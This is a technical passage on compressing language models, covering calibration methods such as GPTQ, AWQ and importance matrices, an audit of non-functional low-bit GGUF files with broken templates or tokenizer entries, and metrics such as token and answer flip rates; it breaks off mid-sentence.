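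### What GPTQ, AWQ and the importance matrix minimise

A small error in a weight matters more if the model often multiplies that weight by a large number. Calibration methods estimate this by running a sample text through the model. Suppose one output of a layer is the sum of its inputs $a_j$ times their weights, and rounding changes each weight by $r_j$. The output then changes by $\sum_j a_j r_j$, and if a bar marks an average over the sample text, the average square of this error is

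$$\sum_j r_j^2\,\overline{a_j^2} \;+\; 2\sum_{i<j} r_i r_j\,\overline{a_i a_j}.$$

Plain rounding to the nearest grid value makes each $r_j$ small and ignores the inputs.

The importance matrix keeps only the first sum. llama.cpp runs the model on a calibration text, records the average square of each input and uses these averages to weight the errors in its scale search. In the example block, suppose the third weight, 0.07, has an importance of 10 and the other three have an importance of 1. With the original scale of 0.0571, the weighted squared error is 0.0017, nearly all of it from the third weight. A scale of 0.068 gives the codes 2, −6, 1 and 4, and reduces the weighted squared error to 0.0004. The third weight is now off by 0.002 instead of 0.013, but the unweighted squared error has grown from 0.00023 to 0.00039. An importance matrix may therefore make a copy less accurate on text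 unlike the calibration text.

llama.cpp's instructions require only a model and a text file for this, and suggest the training part of a collection of Wikipedia articles. The text can be short. Patodiya used 100 passages of 512 tokens each, about 51,000 tokens in total, and for a second matrix 1.5 MB of Python code. The server program vLLM has a version of the method too, described in vLLM's *iMatrix Importance-Weighted Quantization*. It also weights errors by the average square of the input, but lets the user choose a power other than two for the error itself.

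GPTQ takes both sums into account. Kim, El Halabi and colleagues (2025), in *GuidedQuant*, write this type of objective for a whole layer as

$$\lVert XW - X\hat{W} \rVert_F^2,$$

where $X$ contains the layer's inputs for the calibration text, $W$ the original weights and $\hat{W}$ the rounded ones. The expression adds up the squared differences between the layer's old and new outputs. GPTQ rounds the weights one after another and adjusts those still to come to compensate for the error so far.

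Suppose a layer has two weights, 0.12 and 0.32, that must be rounded to multiples of 0.20. Their inputs are nearly always equal, so the output depends almost entirely on the sum of the weights. Plain rounding gives 0.20 and 0.40, which makes the sum 0.16 too large. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.20, an error of 0.08, and lowers the second from 0.32 to 0.24 to compensate. The second then rounds to 0.20, and the sum is only 0.04 too small. GPTQ changes the second weight more than plain rounding does, but keeps the layer's output closer to the original.

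GPTQ requires data on which inputs tend to rise and fall together. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, an importance matrix needs 4,096 averages, while GPTQ needs one for each of about 8.4 million pairs. GPTQ still treats each layer separately, which Kim and colleagues contrast with methods that weight errors by their effect on the model's final predictions.

AWQ, short for activation-aware weight quantization, protects important weights by making them larger before it rounds them. If it doubles a weight and halves the matching input, their product stays the same. The grid stays the same too, unless the doubled weight becomes the largest in its block, so the largest possible rounding error is half what it was in proportion to the weight. AWQ looks for the factors $s$ that minimise

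$$\lVert XW - X\,\mathrm{diag}(s)^{-1}\,Q(\mathrm{diag}(s)\,W) \rVert^2,$$

where $Q$ stands for rounding and $\mathrm{diag}(s)$ multiplies the weights for each input by that input's factor. From the calibration text it needs the typical size of each input, which suggests the factors, and some sample inputs on which to compare them.

Calibration doesn't always improve a 4-bit copy. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) tested copies of Llama 3.1 8B on four benchmarks and gives each copy's average score as a share of the original's:

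| 4-bit format | Plain rounding | GPTQ | AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT4 (evenly spaced) | 97.7% | 97.1% | not listed |
| NVFP4 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.1% |
| MXFP4 | 95.6% | 96.8% | 95.3% |

Switching from MXFP4 to NVFP4 under plain rounding gained 2.4 points, more than either calibration method gained in any format. The test covers one model, and differences of half a point on four benchmarks may be chance. Patodiya found that at two or three bits, calibration can determine whether a small model works at all.

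### Pruning and distillation

Pruning removes parts of a model instead of storing them less precisely. It can set individual weights to zero or delete whole layers. llama.cpp's quantization program can delete layers, and its guide gives an example that removes layers 20, 21 and 22. The program renumbers the remaining layers and writes an ordinary GGUF file. The original layer 23 then receives the output of layer 19, which it never did in training. Developers usually train a pruned model further to repair the damage, but the llama.cpp option only deletes the layers.

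Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate the output of an existing one, the teacher. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B, for example, is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on text from its much larger R1. Its weights come from Llama's, not R1's, so they can't be calculated from R1's weights. A user who runs it under the name "DeepSeek R1" is using a different model that answers in a similar style.

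The two techniques can overlap with quantization. *QUASAR* (2026) lists a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.5-4B that its publisher, YoozLabs, trained by distillation. The student is a low-bit version of the model itself, but training has changed its weights. Anyone recreating the file would have to repeat the training, because rounding Qwen's checkpoint would give different codes.

### Models trained for low precision

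The methods described so far, apart from distillation, round a finished model. Quantization-aware training lets the model adapt to the rounding during training. The training program keeps a precise version of every weight but uses the rounded version to calculate the model's output. It then adjusts the precise version to reduce the errors in that output.

With the scale of 0.0571, a precise weight of 0.083 has the code 1. If training raises the weight slightly to 0.087, the code changes to 2 and the output jumps. Most adjustments are too small to change the code, so they leave the output the same. Ordinary training can't learn from an output that either stays the same or jumps. The usual solution is to ignore the rounding when calculating each adjustment, so that small changes build up in the precise weight until the code changes.

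After training, the developer rounds the precise weights one last time and releases the result. *QATFactory* (2026), a framework for this kind of training, exports the weights with the same settings it used in training, so the exported model needs no separate calibration. It can export files for several programs, including vLLM and llama.cpp.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, in INT4. According to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking* page, which carries Moonshot's description, Moonshot applied quantization-aware training after the main training phase, and all the benchmark results come from the INT4 version. Moonshot calls the speed gained from INT4 "lossless", but the page gives no 16-bit scores for comparison. For a user, the INT4 release is the source, because it is the version that Moonshot tested and published.

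Several other large open models come in low precision:

| Model | Precision of the release |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Most weights in MXFP4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | INT4 |
| Kimi K3 | Experts in MXFP4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro | Experts in a 4-bit floating-point format, most other weights in FP8 |

The entry for DeepSeek V4 comes from a model table that the hosting company FriendliAI reproduces, and NVIDIA gives the same precision for V4 Pro. DeepSeek also offers base versions, which lack the later training for chat, in a mixed-precision format built around FP8. Their weights differ from those of the chat models in more than precision, so they don't serve as higher-precision originals.

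Some users find the missing 16-bit versions hard to believe. In *BF16 when?*, a Hugging Face discussion of Kimi K3, one participant asks for a BF16 release. According to Moonshot's technical report, which another participant quotes, quantization-aware training began with supervised fine-tuning, the first stage after the main training. Moonshot may still have the precise weights from training, but nobody outside the company can compare a copy with them.

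### Rounding a second time

When a volunteer converts an INT4 release to another format, the weights already lie on a grid, and they move again if the new format uses a different one. The codes 2, −7, 1 and 5 from the first example stand for 0.114, −0.400, 0.057 and 0.286. Suppose the developer trained the model with exactly these values, and a second program also uses −8, the sixteenth code that four bits allow. It divides 0.40 by 8 to get a scale of 0.05, and the block becomes 0.10, −0.40, 0.05 and 0.30, so three of the four weights change even though both formats use four bits.

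llama.cpp refuses to quantize an already quantized tensor unless the user sets a special option, and its guide warns that doing so can severely reduce quality. The check fails to catch a release that someone has first unpacked into 16-bit numbers. ubergarm's recipes for Kimi K2.6 start from such a file, labelled BF16, although Moonshot's official release is INT4.

For the largest copy, Q4_X, ubergarm used a modified Q4_0 routine to match Moonshot's grid more closely, and calls the result an approximation of the original design. The smaller copies put most of the weights on much coarser grids. ubergarm measured the perplexity of each on the same Wikipedia text:

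| Copy of Kimi K2.6 | Size | Bits per weight | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4_X | 543.6 GiB | 4.55 | 1.84 |
| IQ3_K | 459.9 GiB | 3.85 | 1.90 |
| smol-IQ3_KS | 388.3 GiB | 3.25 | 1.98 |
| smol-IQ2_KL | 329.2 GiB | 2.76 | 2.22 |
| smol-IQ2_KS | 270.1 GiB | 2.26 | 2.67 |
| smol-IQ1_KT | 218.9 GiB | 1.83 | 3.33 |

The loss is small down to about three bits and then rises quickly. ubergarm recommends the last file "only for the desperate". The list has no perplexity for Moonshot's own release, so readers can compare the smaller copies with Q4_X but can't tell how far Q4_X is from the source.

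Changing the block size can also force a second rounding. *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8*, a copy for the server program SGLang, converts K3's experts from MXFP4 with 32 weights per scale to INT4 with 128, so four blocks that may have had different scales now share one. Going from large blocks to small ones is easier. The Qwen3.5-4B copy from YoozLabs used one scale per 64 weights in training, while its final Q4_0 format has one per 32. A converter can give both halves of a 64-weight block the same scale, and if the new format has all the codes used in the old one, no weight has to change.

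Some conversions preserve the weights' values exactly. In *Kimi K3 GGUF*, hudabey claims to have moved K3's MXFP4 experts into a GGUF file by rearranging bytes, without rounding the weights again. This is possible because llama.cpp has its own MXFP4 format with the same numbers and scales. A format with more bits can sometimes hold the old values exactly as well. Kang and colleagues convert MXFP4 to 8-bit whole numbers, which reach 127. Doubling the MXFP4 numbers turns them into whole numbers of at most 12, and multiplying those by eight gives at most 96, so blocks whose scales differ by a factor of up to eight can share one scale. Between 97.9% and 99.97% of the rows in seven models already met this condition.

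Users can't tell from the new format's name whether a conversion was exact. AMD's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-MXFP4* page describes quantizing the model's experts again, although DeepSeek had already released them in a 4-bit floating-point format. AMD's copy also rounds the experts' inputs to four bits while the model runs, which can change the output even where the stored weights match. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3-NVFP4* (2026) uses the same 4-bit numbers as Moonshot's MXFP4 release. The converter would preserve the weights if it carried over every scale, but could change them again if it searched for better scales. A user would have to restore the weights from both files and compare them to find out which happened.

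## Published files that do not work

Rounding can damage a model so badly that it can no longer perform its task, yet the file may still load and generate text at normal speed. In August 2026, Patodiya ran 327 compressed and 16-bit files, most of them from Ollama's official library, to find out how often such files are published. Much of what follows relies on this one preprint, though others have reproduced parts of it.

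### A screen for 327 files

The audit covered every file in 15 of Ollama's model lines that was at most 8 GB, could write code and had been trained to follow instructions. These 305 files came from 35 model variants (each a single model at a single size), and all but 14 were quantized. The audit also covered 22 files from 12 popular Hugging Face repositories, with labels from Q2_K to Q4_K_M.

Patodiya first gave each file 15 short tasks from HumanEval+, a collection of 164 Python programming tasks. A task counts as solved if the model's code passes all of that task's tests, and a file had to solve at least 9 tasks to pass. The 15 tasks had to be ones that any working copy could solve, so Patodiya used the first 15 of the 39 tasks that all 23 working versions of Qwen2.5-Coder had solved in an earlier study. If the 15 tasks had been picked at random from the full collection, at least one of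 those working versions would have scored below 9 in 94% of draws.

A low score may only mean that the model was weak before compression, so the audit compared each file with versions of the same model at six or more bits. It flagged any file that solved at most 2 of the 15 tasks when those versions typically solved at least 8. Patodiya then ran the flagged files on all 164 tasks and classed a file as non-functional if it solved fewer than 10% of them (at most 16).

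Seven of the 305 official files (2.3%) were suspects, and all seven failed the full test:

| Model | Quantization label | Tasks solved out of 164 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Q2_K, Q3_K_S, Q3_K_M, Q3_K_L | 0 each |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters) | Q2_K | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q2_K | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | 6 |

All seven files that failed are low-bit versions of models with at most four billion parameters. The audit contained 48 such files, so about one in seven failed. None of the other 257 files was a suspect. Four of the seven failures belong to a single model, so the share of affected variants, 3 of 35, better indicates how often this happens. That share is uncertain because there are so few cases, and Patodiya gives a range of 3% to 22%.

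A failed file's output can look normal at first. When given the task of writing a function that returns the length of a string, the Q2_K version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B produced unrelated words until it reached the length limit. The Q3_K_M version wrote a sensible introduction, the first line of the function and a description of what the function does, but never wrote the code to do it. Ollama's *qwen2.5-coder:3b-instruct-q2_K* page describes the Qwen series as having "significant improvements in code generation" and doesn't mention that this file can't generate code. When Patodiya downloaded the five failed Qwen and Phi files again in October, Ollama was still serving identical files.

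A second team found unusable files with a test unrelated to code. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, asked compressed models to define 429 rare English words and use each in sentences. Three of Ollama's Q2_K files scored close to zero on both tasks. One was the Phi-3.5-mini file from the table, and another was a version of Qwen2.5-3B, the general-purpose relative of the failed coding model. Singh and colleagues make no claim about the cause.

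### Rebuilding the failed files

A failed file may have been damaged during conversion, or its publisher may have used a quantization recipe that breaks the model. To find out which, Patodiya downloaded the original Qwen and Phi checkpoints and quantized them again with the recipe that Ollama's files seemed to use. The rebuilds used no importance matrix because Ollama's files lacked the metadata entries that llama.cpp adds when it uses one.

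The four Qwen rebuilds each matched Ollama's file in all 434 tensors and gave exactly the same answers to the 15 screening tasks. Current versions of llama.cpp store 32 of the Phi model's tensors in the 3-bit format Q3_K, while Ollama's file stores them in Q2_K. With those 32 set to Q2_K, all 197 tensors in the Phi rebuild matched. None of Ollama's five files was corrupt, since each contained exactly the numbers that its recipe produces from the developer's weights.

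The software that ran the files did not cause the failures either. All five files failed on both an NVIDIA and an Apple GPU, and an outside reader reproduced the failure with the Q3_K_M file on a computer without a GPU, using a later version of Ollama. The conversion tools also worked, because a Q4_K_M file rebuilt from the same Qwen checkpoint solved 129 of the 164 tasks.

Why the two Llama files fail remains unexplained. Meta requires users to accept a licence before they download that checkpoint, and Patodiya did not rebuild it. Calibrated copies by unsloth, another publisher, solved only 1 and 4 of the 15 screening tasks, so calibration may not be enough to make this model work at such low precision.

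### The effect of an importance matrix

Patodiya next quantized the Qwen checkpoint with an importance matrix, a set of calibration statistics that llama.cpp uses to weight rounding errors by how much they matter. The source weights, the software and each tensor's format stayed the same. The ranges in the table cover matrices made from different calibration texts, and the perplexities were measured on a Wikipedia text.

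| Version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Tasks solved without matrix | Tasks solved with matrix | Perplexity without matrix | Perplexity with matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2_K | 0 | 106–113 | 66,391 | 14–15 |
| Q3_K_S | 0 | 13–30 | 920 | 214–217 |
| Q3_K_M | 0 | 76–89 | 333 | 71–73 |
| Q3_K_L | 0 | 80–86 | 373 | about 70 |

For comparison, the 16-bit model has a perplexity of 11.5. Ollama's Q4_K_M file has one of 12.1 and solves 132 tasks.

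At three of the four levels, one calibration step turned a useless file into one that solves between 46% and 69% of the tasks. The fourth, Q3_K_S, remained poor with every importance matrix. Files by the volunteer bartowski, who also uses importance matrices, support the result. They solved 104 tasks at Q2_K, 81 at Q3_K_M and 77 at Q3_K_L.

The calibrated Q2_K version did best, which is odd because it has the fewest bits. Patodiya has not found out why the 3-bit versions recovered less. At each of the three levels that recovered, a matrix from Python code led to 6 to 13 more solved tasks than one from Wikipedia, although the perplexities of the resulting versions differed by at most 4%. Some of the recovery may have nothing to do with the calibration text, because llama.cpp also switches to a different method of searching for scales when it receives a matrix.

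Phi-3.5-mini gained less from calibration. Storing the 32 tensors in Q3_K instead of Q2_K added 0.2 bits per weight and raised the uncalibrated version from 0 to 21 solved tasks. Adding a matrix raised it to 37, half of the 74 that Ollama's 4-bit file solves. The format change alone lowered perplexity from 184 to 12.3, not far from the 16-bit model's 6.9, which would have suggested a fuller recovery than the task results show.

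The uncalibrated recipe doesn't ruin every small model. Ollama's low-bit files of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B also match uncalibrated rebuilds in every tensor, yet they solve 13 to 15 of the 15 screening tasks. This is surprising because one would expect compression to harm the smaller model more. The Q2_K file did do worse on 49 other HumanEval+ tasks, solving 10, while a 4-bit file of the same model solved 28.

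File size doesn't reliably predict whether a file works either. An uncalibrated 1.8 GB Q4_0 file of the 3B model solves all 15 screening tasks, while the 1.7 GB Q3_K_L file solves none. The smaller 0.5B model seems to work at Q2_K, but its files contain little data in that format. Its rows are 896 weights long and don't divide evenly into groups of 256, so llama.cpp stores many of its tensors in 4-bit formats instead. As a result, the files labelled Q2_K and Q3_K average 5.4 to 5.9 bits per weight.

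llama.cpp has a safeguard against uncalibrated low-bit files, but it doesn't cover these. The program refuses to produce its very lowest-bit formats without an importance matrix and deliberately exempts Q2_K and the Q3_K mixtures.

### Why the first diagnosis was wrong

The first version of the audit attributed the failures to defective conversion. Patodiya had compared Ollama's Qwen and Phi files with bartowski's files of the same models at the same quantization levels, and only bartowski's worked. But bartowski had used an importance matrix, which the quantization label doesn't show, so the files differed in how they were quantized as well as in who published them.

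The GitHub user mitoyosh suggested that missing calibration might be the cause. Patodiya tested this with the matched rebuilds, and the supposed defect turned up in them too. The first comparison of tensors wrongly showed every rebuild as different from Ollama's file, because it hashed the tensors in the order each file stored them. A comparison that ignored the order showed that the tensors were the same.

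Files from other publishers can mislead in the opposite direction. Two other publishers on Hugging Face have byte-identical copies of Ollama's failed Phi file, and a third upload has the same tensors with different metadata. bartowski's calibrated file at the same compression level solves 34 tasks, but someone who tried only the other four files would see them all fail and might conclude that nobody can compress Phi-3.5-mini this far.

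Researchers who use registry files can make this mistake too. SynConfRoute, a 2026 study of code completion, measured 0% for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at Q2_K in Ollama and attributed the score to the low precision. Patodiya's calibrated versions solve about two thirds of HumanEval+ at the same precision. However, nobody has confirmed that SynConfRoute used the failed file.

### Missing and altered chat templates

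A copy can also fail because of what is packaged with the weights. For example, a chat model may not stop at the end of its answer if the prompt lacks the template markers it was trained on. Two of the 22 community files did badly in the audit, and both were TheBloke's copies of deepseek-coder-6.7B, which came with an empty chat template. When Patodiya ran them with that template on an NVIDIA GPU, 87% of one copy's answers and 94% of the other's reached the 768-token limit.

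The empty template does not fully explain the failures. With the template from Ollama's version of the same model, the two files still solved only 5 and 6 of the 15 screening tasks on the NVIDIA GPU, but 13 and 15 on an Apple one. Damaged weights would probably have failed on both GPUs. Patodiya did not rebuild these files and classifies their failures as dependent on the system that runs the files.

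Templates that are present can still be wrong. Publishers sometimes edit them to work around a bug or add a feature. In September 2026, the developer of *ggufdoctor*, a program that checks the templates in GGUF files, surveyed the 400 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, with at most two per publisher. The program ran the same conversations through each file's template and the source model's, then compared the resulting prompts. It could compare only 185 repositories, mainly because many of the others listed no source model or one that had since disappeared. In 26 of the 185 (14.1%), the file's template produced a different prompt from the source model's.

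Most of these differences would not show up in ordinary chat. Twenty of the 26 repositories differed when the conversation involved tool calling, in which an application gives the model a list of functions and runs the ones the model calls. Four differed only in this case, including Qwen's own GGUF release of Qwen2.5-3B, so even a file from the original developer may not match its source. Nobody has independently reviewed the survey, which compared prompts rather than answers and so doesn't establish how many of the 26 perform worse.

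The program that runs the model may also replace the template. When a user imports a GGUF file, Ollama compares the file's template with 37 known ones. If it is fewer than 100 single-character changes away from one of them, Ollama replaces it with a template of its own. When *ggufdoctor*'s developer tried ten templates, Ollama matched only one.

A missing template doesn't always make a model worse. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on 200 mathematics questions, each with one worked example in the prompt. All six were more accurate without their chat template, most by a wide margin. The worked example may have shown the models what form the answer should take, which a bare request for code doesn't do.

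### Missing tokenizer information

Many tokenizers work in two stages. The first, called pre-tokenization, splits the text into pieces such as words, numbers and runs of spaces. The second builds tokens within each piece. Models use different rules for the first stage, so a GGUF file has to name the right one. If it doesn't, llama.cpp uses a default rule, which the program's maintainers described in 2024 as wrong "in almost all cases". The model then receives a prompt split in ways that rarely or never occurred in its training.

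The maintainers fixed the converter that year, but the fix doesn't repair existing files. In the 2026 audit, 26 of Ollama's 305 files still lacked the entry. llama.cpp detects the missing entry at startup and logs a warning, which a user quotes in *Missing pre-tokenizer type, model should be regenerated*, a discussion on Hugging Face: "GENERATION QUALITY WILL BE DEGRADED!" Someone using a chat window may never open the log.

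How much harm the missing entry does is less clear. All 12 files of deepseek-coder-1.3B lack it, and they solved only 1 to 6 of the 15 screening tasks. Even the 16-bit file solved 16 of 164, or 10%, whereas DeepSeek, using its own prompt, reports 65.2% on HumanEval, the version of the collection with weaker tests. The default rule changes 6% to 8% of the tokens in the prompts, mostly indentation and spacing, which are part of Python's grammar. In the screen, 59% of the code these files produced was not valid Python, and about half of those errors involved indentation.

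The missing entry alone does not explain the failures, because the other 14 files without it work. Those files belong to two larger models, deepseek-coder-6.7B and starcoder2-15B. Larger models may be less affected by oddly divided text, or something else may be wrong with the 1.3B files. Patodiya leaves the cause open.

The count of seven failures leaves out these 12 files because a file became a suspect only if higher-precision versions of the same model worked, and here every version did badly. Full tests found eight more official files that solve at most 16 of the 164 tasks. Seven are versions of deepseek-coder-1.3B, and the eighth is an 8-bit version of Gemma 3 270M.

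### A test before publication

Patodiya found no sign on Ollama's pages or in the files' metadata that anyone had tested the files before release, and proposes that registries test files before publishing them. Some publishers, such as IBM, already do something similar. IBM's process for producing GGUF files of its Granite models has included user acceptance testing for language models since Granite 4.0.

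The proposed test first compares a file's perplexity with that of a 16-bit version, if one is available. Any file whose perplexity is many times higher needs a closer look. Every file then goes through the 15-task screen, and the registry publishes it if it solves at least 9 tasks and its perplexity raised no concern.

A file that fails either check but isn't a suspect has to solve 17 of the full set of 164 tasks. The registry rebuilds a suspect from the source checkpoint to find the cause, then makes a calibrated version and runs the same test on it. If the calibrated version also fails, the registry doesn't offer that level of quantization. Patodiya had full results for 16 of the audit's flagged files that weren't suspects. Under this rule, the registry would publish eight of them and withhold the other eight, including the seven versions of deepseek-coder-1.3B.

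Screening a file takes 12 to 105 seconds on one consumer GPU, with a median of 30, not counting the download. At 30 seconds each, all 305 official files would take about two and a half hours. Rebuilding a file takes more work, but only suspect files need it.

Simpler checks that don't run the model's code are less reliable. Patodiya looked for answers that repeat themselves or reach the length limit, which caught four of the seven failures. The other three files produced short answers that looked normal. Perplexity would have caught all five of the failed files for which Patodiya measured it, since each had at least 27 times the perplexity of its 16-bit model. But the suggested threshold of 10 to 25 times came after those measurements, and nobody has checked how many working files it would flag.

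To check whether the screen passes files that do not work, Patodiya tested 66 files that had passed on 49 other tasks, and ran further tests where the result was unclear. All 66 solved at least 17 tasks, so none was a non-working file that the screen had missed. The sample is too small to rule out misses elsewhere. At 95% confidence, the random part of the sample is compatible with up to 22 non-functional files among 223 that had passed.

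The screen can only detect severe damage. The Q2_K version of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B passes with 13 of 15, although it solves far fewer of the other tasks than the 4-bit version does. The screening tasks also came from results with Qwen2.5-Coder, the family that accounts for four of the seven failures, and may suit other models less well. The scoring program can also make mistakes. It first failed every file on one task because that task's slow tests timed out. Correcting this cut the number of files below the pass mark from 50 to 39 but left the seven suspects unchanged.

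All 15 tasks are in Python, and none gives the model a tool to call. A file that passes may still translate badly, have lost much of its ability in a less common language, or have a template that breaks tool calling.

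## How weight errors become changed answers

A copy that passes a check for severe damage can still answer many questions differently from its source. Rounding changes almost every weight, but most of these changes don't affect the generated text. Whether they do depends on how close the source was to producing a different token.

### From weights to tokens

A language model's layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, called features, and the output matrix turns the features into logits. If $h$ is the list of features and $w_i$ the column of the output matrix for token $i$, the logit is $z_i = h \cdot w_i$. When compression changes both a little, the logit changes by

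$$\Delta z_i = \Delta h \cdot w_i + h \cdot \Delta w_i + \Delta h \cdot \Delta w_i.$$

Rounding errors in the layers enter through $\Delta h$, and errors in the output matrix through $\Delta w_i$.

*PRISM* (Lin and Sun, 2026) uses this structure to trace a copy's drift to its origin. It measures whether the features have grown or shrunk overall, whether their arrangement has changed, and how far the output matrix has moved. Low-bit rounding mainly distorted the arrangement. GGUF copies also round the output matrix, and at high bit widths this rounding accounted for most of the estimated drift. The estimate is an upper limit on how much the copy's prediction error can differ from the source's, and is far above the measured difference. It still ranked quantized copies in roughly the right order, with an average rank correlation of 0.875 (1 would mean the same order).

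Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter. For greedy decoding, the most important difference is the gap between the leading token and the runner-up:

$$g = z_1 - z_2 = \ln\frac{p_1}{p_2}.$$

The runner-up takes the lead if compression reduces this gap by more than $g$.

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens. In a close call, the source model gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the compressed copy gives them 0.36, 0.39 and 0.25. The gap between the first two tokens (the first token's logit minus the second's) falls from 0.13 to −0.08, so the copy picks a different token. When there is a clear favourite, the source gives 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, and the copy gives 0.86, 0.10 and 0.04. The gap falls from 2.71 to 2.15, so the copy picks the same token as the source. Compression changed the gap more in the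 second example (by 0.56, compared with 0.21), but a user would see no difference.

### Four measures of drift

A token flip is a position at which the copy's most probable token differs from the source's. To count token flips, a tester runs both models on the same text and compares their predictions at each of its $T$ positions. If $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the source's and the copy's probabilities at position $t$, then

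$$\text{token flip rate} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\arg\max p_t \neq \arg\max q_t\bigr],$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.

KL divergence and total variation compare all the probabilities and not only the leading token:

$$\text{KL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\ln\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}, \qquad \text{TV} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\frac{1}{2}\sum_{v}\bigl|p_t(v)-q_t(v)\bigr|.$$

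The inner sums run over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. In the close call, the KL divergence is $0.40\ln(0.40/0.36) + 0.35\ln(0.35/0.39) = 0.0043$ nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The total variation is $\tfrac12(0.04+0.04) = 0.04$, so 4% of the probability has moved from one token to another.

| | Close call | Clear favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 |
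| Copy | 0.36, 0.39, 0.25 | 0.86, 0.10, 0.04 |
| Token flip | Yes | No |
| KL divergence | 0.0043 | 0.0103 |
| Total variation | 0.04 | 0.04 |

KL divergence is more than twice as high in the case where the top token stayed the same, because it depends on the ratios between probabilities, and a rise from 0.06 to 0.10 is proportionally large. Total variation depends on the differences between probabilities, which are equal in the two cases. Neither measure depends on which token is most likely, so its value at a single position doesn't show whether the top token changed.

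An answer flip requires a test with known answers. It is a question that the source gets right and the copy wrong, or the reverse. With $c_i = 1$ if the source answers question $i$ correctly and 0 if not, and $c'_i$ the same for the copy, the rate over $N$ questions is

$$\text{answer flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |c_i - c'_i|.$$

A change from one wrong answer to another doesn't count.

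### One token and the text that follows

When two models write freely, each continues its own text. With greedy decoding, their outputs match until the first token flip. After that they are continuing different texts, which could lead even two identical models to write different replies.

Even a small flip rate affects many replies. If 2% of tokens flipped independently, a 100-token reply would have only a $0.98^{100}$, or 13%, chance of staying the same. Flips tend to cluster, according to *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026), so more than 13% of replies should stay the same. Many of the changed replies will have the same meaning in different words.

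In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) asked the 16-bit Llama 2 70B and an 8-bit copy what happens to a satellite's orbit when its speed decreases. The two answers were identical up to "The satellite's orbital radius will", where the original continued with "increase" and the copy with "decrease". Each model then supported its answer with several sentences of physics. One pair of replies isn't enough to tell how often this happens, and two runs of the same model can also diverge this way if the program picks tokens at random.

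### How equal accuracy hides changed answers

Suppose a source answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. Its compressed copy gets 60 of those wrong, but gets 58 right that the source had missed:

| | Copy right | Copy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Source right** | 640 | 60 |
| **Source wrong** | 58 | 242 |

The copy's accuracy is 69.8%, only 0.2 points lower, although 118 results have changed. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, put the relation into a formula. If $V$ results change and a fraction $f$ of them are gains, then

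$$\text{copy's score} = \text{source's score} + \frac{V(2f-1)}{N}.$$

Here $V = 118$ and $f = 58/118 = 0.49$. Because $f$ is close to one half, the score hardly changes, however large $V$ is.

Equal scores only weakly limit how many answers can change. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues prove in *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) that if two models both have accuracy $\alpha$, the share of questions that both get right can lie anywhere between $\max(0, 2\alpha-1)$ and $\alpha$. For two models that score 60%, the range is 20% to 60%. At the lower end, 40% of all questions would go from right to wrong in the compressed copy and another 40% from wrong to right, so 80% of the results would change while the score stayed the same.

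Real copies are far less extreme. Dutta and colleagues, who introduced answer flips as a measure of compression's effects, tested five chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families, with 6 to 70 billion parameters. They applied six quantization methods, though not every method to every model, and used ten tasks. The table gives part of their results on MMLU, a test with four options per question. Each entry shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, then the answer flip rate.

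| Model | 16-bit accuracy | GPTQ, 8-bit | bitsandbytes, 8-bit | AWQ, 4-bit | bitsandbytes, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.2% | +0.08 / 0.6% | −0.30 / 4.2% | −0.62 / 7.5% | −1.51 / 10.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 53.5% | +0.07 / 0.4% | −0.10 / 3.4% | −0.15 / 6.4% | −1.31 / 8.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.2% | −0.01 / 0.3% | −0.55 / 3.3% | −0.76 / 4.1% | −0.78 / 5.7% |
| Yi 6B | 63.0% | +0.15 / 1.4% | 0.00 / 3.6% | −1.00 / 7.7% | −2.07 / 10.9% |
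| Yi 34B | 74.9% | +0.03 / 1.1% | +0.05 / 2.5% | −0.68 / 4.5% | −1.57 / 7.4% |

The 8-bit copy of Yi 6B made with the bitsandbytes library has exactly the same accuracy as its source, but 3.6% of its results differ. The bitsandbytes 8-bit method rounds both the weights and, while the model runs, the layers' inputs. GPTQ rounds only the weights, which probably explains much of the difference between the two 8-bit columns. Flips were generally less common in larger models and on easier tasks.

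More answers flipped on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model writes out its solution to each problem, so an early token flip can alter every later step. An 8-bit copy of Cohere's Command R+ solved 69.5% of the problems, the same share as the original, but 12.4% of the results had flipped.

### Why gains and losses nearly cancel

Rounding changes a model's wrong answers more easily than its correct ones, because the top option tends to have a smaller lead in probability when it is wrong. On MMLU, Dutta and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B's top option was ahead of the next by 0.76 when it was correct and 0.43 when it was wrong. Without this difference, one would expect rounding to do much more harm than good, because any change to a correct answer makes it wrong, but only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer corrects it.

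The figures for the AWQ copy of that model show how the two effects balance. It changed 3.8% of the source's correct answers and 9.5% of its wrong ones. As the source was right on 63.2% of the questions, that comes to

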